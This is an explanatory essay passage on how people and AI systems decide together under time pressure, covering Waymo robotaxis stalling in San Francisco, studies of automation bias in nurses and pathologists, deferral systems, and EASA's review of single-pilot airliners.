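On Saturday 20 December, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Alphabet's Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that after traffic lights went dark at major junctions, Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

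Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the cars also request confirmation from a person before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

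A backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them:

growth in backlog = requests per minute − answers per minute.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 40. At 30 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach a person. A system that works well on ordinary days can therefore fail abruptly when demand only doubles.

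Dark traffic lights were familiar to the software, but having so many at once was unusual, so this was a case of familiar causes in unusual proportions rather than a new mechanism. It exposed a weakness of deferring to people. Deferral works well when difficult cases arrive separately, but a disaster can make every car need help at the same time, just when people are busiest.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet and society at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing them could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

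Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over, and returned them to depots in waves. The service was running normally again by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company then began updating the cars with information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In its account, Waymo did not say how often the people answering the requests had corrected a car, which would show how much safety the requests had added in return for the delay.

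By August 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On 4 July, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed, and that one caught fire after driving over fireworks. No injuries were reported. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also describes the incident.

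On 18 November a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This time Waymo had followed the storm in advance and put fewer cars on the road, which did not prevent the problem but left fewer cars to get stuck. It paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

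Waymo says it has improved road safety, based on more than 100 million miles of driverless travel. That can be true even if its cars handle unusual conditions badly. If one mile in 1,000 is unusual and crashes are 20 times as likely there, the overall crash rate rises by only about 2%. A car that stops when it is uncertain may also avoid a crash but block the street and delay a fire engine, which a crash rate doesn't count. Regulators have had other safety concerns besides stalled cars. The day before the November storm, they barred Waymo's fleet from California freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

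None of these reports compares the cars with human taxi drivers on the same streets. Many human drivers were also stuck during the power cut, and Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the dark traffic lights. A comparison would need to measure how long each kind of driver blocked junctions and how often each crashed.

### How much time people had

| Case | Time available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
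| Mann Gulch | Under a minute once the foreman lit his fire | The foreman's idea saved only him |
| Soviet missile alert | About 10 minutes | The duty officer correctly judged it false |
| San Francisco power cut | Seconds or minutes at each junction | Requests to people outran their answers |
| Manhattan evacuation | Hours | Boats carried about 500,000 people |
| Three Mile Island | Hours | Operators kept the wrong explanation |
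| Fukushima Daini | About two and a half days before heat removal returned to the first reactor | Staff restored cooling at all four reactors |

More time helped at Fukushima Daini, where staff used it to obtain equipment and could monitor each reactor on working instruments. It helped much less at Three Mile Island, where operators spent hours acting on a mistaken idea of what the water level meant. People can keep misreading a gauge as long as they trust what it used to mean, so the benefit of extra time depended partly on whether new information could correct a wrong explanation.

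The cases also show that getting other people to act on an answer can take longer than finding it. Dodge thought of the escape fire within seconds, but the crew would have needed longer to understand it. A computer that proposed it just as quickly would not have solved this problem, because the men would still have had about 15 seconds to decide whether to trust it.

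## Experiments and trials in which people and AI decide together

People who work with an AI system often have to decide quickly whether to trust its advice, much as the crew at Mann Gulch had to judge their foreman's idea. An expert who would outperform the AI in a rare case when working alone may fail to do so after seeing its answer.

### Teams compared with the better partner

In a typical experiment, people do a task alone, an AI system does it alone, and then people do it with the AI's advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their measure was Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

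*g* = (team's average score − comparison score) / standard deviation.

The human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the teams scored about 6 points above the people and 2 points below the better partner. The second comparison slightly understates the teams' performance, because the higher of two measured scores is often higher partly by chance.

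The average combines two opposite results. Teams did better than either people or AI alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which one group of researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
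| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so the results depended heavily on that judgment.

The people in the bird experiment were better than the AI at the task overall, so the result may be less encouraging for experts in emergencies than it seems. The usual claim about novel emergencies is that the AI does better on ordinary days and the expert does better in rare cases. Such an expert learns from many ordinary cases that the AI is usually right, and then has to recognise the exception. The hotel review experiments may therefore be the closer comparison.

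Studies of newer AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, such as language models. The agents extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

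*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it did much worse than the model did without them.

Teams of people and AI sometimes do better than either alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates and could choose when to delegate. They were right just over a third of the time alone and 81.7% of the time with the AI. Someone who always picked the best AI teammate for each question would have been right about three-quarters of the time. But people seldom overruled the AI, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers. It probably helped that many people can recognise a right answer they could not have produced. Recognising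 a good plan for an emergency is harder.

Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments that divided the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) directly tested what happens to people's judgment when the AI is wrong. In the study, 450 nursing students at Ohio State University and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an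 emergency, the AI's notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

Participants were meant to give high ratings to patients who were becoming emergencies and low ratings to the rest. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that they did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than with no AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The percentages describe how well the ratings separated the two groups, so a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose that without AI the average rating is 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. The most accurate predictions would widen the gap to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. The most misleading ones would shrink it to 0.2 points or reverse it, so that participants worried more about the patients who were safe.

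In this experiment, the AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it. Each was strong where the other was weak, which should have made them well suited to working together. But participants did not reliably recognise when the AI's prediction was wrong. After seeing it, they misjudged those easy cases and lost most of their advantage over the AI.

Explanations did little to protect people from the AI's errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the AI's notes pointed to data that did not support its prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that, in a different task, explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions, but much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong.

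The participants were mostly students, and they could not examine a patient or ask a colleague. Morey and colleagues also chose cases to cover good and bad AI performance, so the results show how much damage a wrong prediction can do but not how often it happens. A rough calculation combines the two. Take the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and suppose that every prediction is either very good or very misleading. The AI then helps on average if the share of good predictions, *p*, satisfies

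60*p* > 108(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must be above 64%. If 95% of predictions are good, participants gain 52% on average. If a new disease cuts the share to 40%, they lose 41%. A hospital that tested the team only on ordinary patients would see the gain and have no warning of the loss.

### Advice under time pressure

The four conditions in the nursing experiment varied the AI's support but not the time people had. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) also varied the time. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by following a set of rules, which required no medical training. Some saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, some answered first and then saw it, and others had no AI or a random mixture.

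Swaroop and colleagues ran an experiment with 316 people, some of whom worked against a timer. Among those who did, people who saw the AI's advice first answered faster than people in the other arrangements and followed wrong advice more often. The experiment found no such difference among people without the timer. In another experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Once they had worked against the timer, they behaved much the same without it. If this carries over to real work, a busy shift could leave people in the habit of accepting advice quickly when they no longer need to hurry.

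Experts show a similar but milder effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimates. In both rounds, they had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from hurrying. But about 7% of the time, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other evidence contradicts it.

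Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts relied on the AI more when they had to hurry. Researchers often measure such reliance with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first one, though more experienced experts relied on the AI less. Such weighting is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert. In a novel case, it would move an expert with a good estimate about halfway towards a bad one from the AI.

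Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Reading advice and checking it both take time, so the effect of time pressure may depend on which is quicker in a given task.

None of these tasks was an emergency. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (2026) presents Relative Advantage Theory, an account of how people make decisions with AI in emergencies. It offers initial evidence consistent with the theory's core assumptions, which is a reason to test the theory further but not enough to base the design of a control room on.

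### The person kept in reserve

Many organisations plan to let automation do the routine work and have a person take over in emergencies. A weakness of this plan is that the person will have been watching the work instead of doing it.

Someone who takes over from automation has to find out what has been happening before they can act well. The Flight 72 captain had already been flying by hand for two minutes when the nose dropped, but the Air France 447 copilots had to take control and interpret faulty readings at the same time.

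Better automation can make the problem worse, because skilled intuition depends on practice and a reviewer of a very good system gets hardly any practice at catching its errors. Suppose a person reviews 50 of an AI's decisions a day. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer has one error to catch every 20 working days. If it is wrong once in 10,000, they have one every 200 working days, or about one a year. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not raise an alarm, and the system may well have no alarm for a new kind of danger.

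People's skills may also fade when they work with AI, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight likely ones on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics in Poland introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

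*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
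| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish decline corresponds to a ratio of 0.73, so the Norwegian results narrowly rule out a fall of that size but not a slightly smaller one. The two studies also counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors did only about 180 colonoscopies each with AI, and it did not help them find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it, and years of use could have a different effect.

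Pilots can also lack a skill because they never practised it, as on Air France 447. More hours of ordinary manual flying might have maintained the copilots' general handling skills without preparing them for unreliable speed readings at cruising altitude.

Practicing without automation is the obvious remedy, though the simulator test with several failures suggests the practice should be varied and unpredictable. None of the colonoscopy studies compared doctors who always used AI with doctors who regularly worked without it, so they don't show how much unaided practice a hospital should schedule.

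Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice, which also gives them practice in working alone. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. However, it takes longer, and experts who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. These findings can both be right, because seeing advice early helps when it is usually good, as in most clinical studies, while deciding first helps when it may be wrong.

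General training about AI may not be enough to keep doctors from following a model's wrong advice. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors with such training still followed it.

### Four ways to divide the decisions

Organisations can also change who decides. The options differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing, which matters a lot when time is short.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example | Danger in a novel emergency |
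|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | The system acts | Ground-collision avoidance for an unconscious fighter pilot | Nobody corrects a wrong action |
| Human veto | The system acts | Autoland with conscious pilots on board | The person notices too late |
| Human in the loop | The system waits | Bail judges with an algorithm's advice | The person runs out of time or copies bad advice |
| Deferral | The system acts, except in cases it passes on | Waymo's requests for confirmation | The system passes on the wrong cases, or too many at once |

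Deferral is appealing because it uses the person only where the person should do better. The system should pass on a case when

AI's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of delay.

If a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, this becomes

*h* − *a* > *d*,

where *h* is the person's chance of being right, *a* is the AI's and *d* is the cost of delay. Suppose the person would be right 85% of the time and the AI 70%. With a delay cost of 0.05, the system should pass the case on. If a river is rising and the delay cost is 0.20, the AI should decide even though the person is more accurate. The cost also depends on how many cases the system passes on, as the backlog in San Francisco showed.

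The rule uses estimates of *h* and *a* from past cases. Suppose the AI was 95% accurate in those cases and the person 85%, but conditions change and their accuracy falls to 50% and 70%. The system would still keep every case, although the person is now much better. If both had fallen by the same amount, the rule would still choose correctly, because only the difference between them matters. Deferral therefore fails when a change harms the AI much more than the person, which is when people most want an expert to take over.

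A separate check for unusual data could force the system to hand the decision to a person. This would help with record heat, when the temperature is outside the range of past cases. It would not help on the burned hills above Ruidoso if the model received only rainfall data, because the rainfall could be within the normal range even though the fire had changed its effect.

The person's accuracy can also change over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that accounts for such changes by tracking the expert's recent record. In an image-labelling test with a simulated expert whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session, the system raised accuracy from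 90.4% to 93.7%.

Most of this gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern of decline. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points. In an emergency at three in the morning, the expert's decline may not follow that pattern, and feedback would then matter more. But the system only learns whether the expert is right in the cases it passes to the expert, so a system that rarely defers cannot detect that a tired expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on a few extra cases to check for this, which would be hard to justify during a crisis. They also assume that the task stays the same, so their method does not address a change in the emergency.

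### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A person who receives advice in a new situation usually can't tell how accurate the AI is there. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when even a perfectly rational person can be sure of benefiting from such advice. In their basic model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity. The person can safely give the AI's estimate some weight only if

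*γ* < *δv*.

Here *γ* is the greatest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, which measures how far they tend to err in the same direction. The lowest possible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth is *δ*, and *v* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If *δ* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.4, then *γ* must be below 0.2. A better expert has a lower *v*, so the AI's errors can overlap less with theirs before the advice stops being safe to use. With a *v* of 0.1, *γ* must be below 0.05.

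Byun and Wilder then found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Telling a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not consistently remove it. But on the medical questions with misleading clues, people and models made different mistakes. How much the errors overlap seems to depend on the task, so a team that works well on familiar cases may gain less on unfamiliar ones.

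Another approach gives the AI a narrower job than deciding. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which an expert lists the possible answers, such as diagnoses, and the AI removes unlikely ones and adds others. The method separately limits how often the AI may remove the right answer and how often it may fail to add a right answer that the expert missed. It uses past cases to set the thresholds that enforce these limits, so the guarantees hold only if new cases resemble past ones. Noorani and colleagues point out that experts may also change how they make their lists as they get used to the AI.

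For changing conditions, they have a version that adjusts its thresholds after every case. If the expert's list included the right answer, the new threshold for keeping answers is

*b* + *η*(*m* − *ε*),

where *b* is the old threshold, *m* is 1 if the AI wrongly removed the right answer and 0 if it did not, *ε* is the error rate the users will accept, and *η* sets the size of each step. With an *ε* of 0.05 and an *η* of 0.1, a mistake raises the threshold by 0.095. If a new disease meant that the threshold should rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the system would have to make at least four mistakes, and learn the right answer each time, before it got there. A hospital in an epidemic might be able to accept that, but an aircraft crew could not.

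### Airliners with fewer pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recently had to consider an allocation of this kind. Large airliners now fly with at least two pilots. EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study two alternatives. FLYER describes these as removing one pilot from the cockpit for part of the flight, or flying with a single pilot throughout. According to EASA, either alternative had to be at least as safe as flying with today's crews.

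The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" even for the first alternative, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current cockpits could not adequately reduce: a pilot who becomes incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and the loss of a colleague who checks each action. The project also examined boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which could affect a resting pilot called back to the cockpit in an emergency.

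A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why incapacitation matters. If one pilot in 100,000 becomes incapacitated during a flight, and the two pilots' illnesses are unrelated, a two-pilot crew loses both on one flight in ten billion. With a single pilot and an automatic system that lands safely 99 times in 100, the aircraft is lost on one flight in ten million, or 1,000 times as often. Food poisoning or smoke could disable both pilots, so the real difference would be smaller. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of a second pilot who notices a colleague's mistakes.

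The study had to rely on analysing hazards because serious accidents are so rare that trial flights could hardly show whether flying with fewer pilots is more dangerous. An airline would need about three million flights without an accident to be 95% confident that the accident rate was no higher than one in a million. The study therefore did not show that flights with fewer pilots were more dangerous, and its conclusion rested on placing the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot.

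EASA paused its work on the rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency will reconsider only after companies have developed and rigorously tested "smart cockpit" systems, which would manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an autonomous backup. Pilots' unions, which have jobs as well as safety to protect, welcomed the decision.

EASA still expects more AI in cockpits and is moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Even with two pilots, their opinions may not be independent if both can see the same AI recommendation. If the AI is wrong and both follow it, the second pilot's check provides much less protection than it does today.
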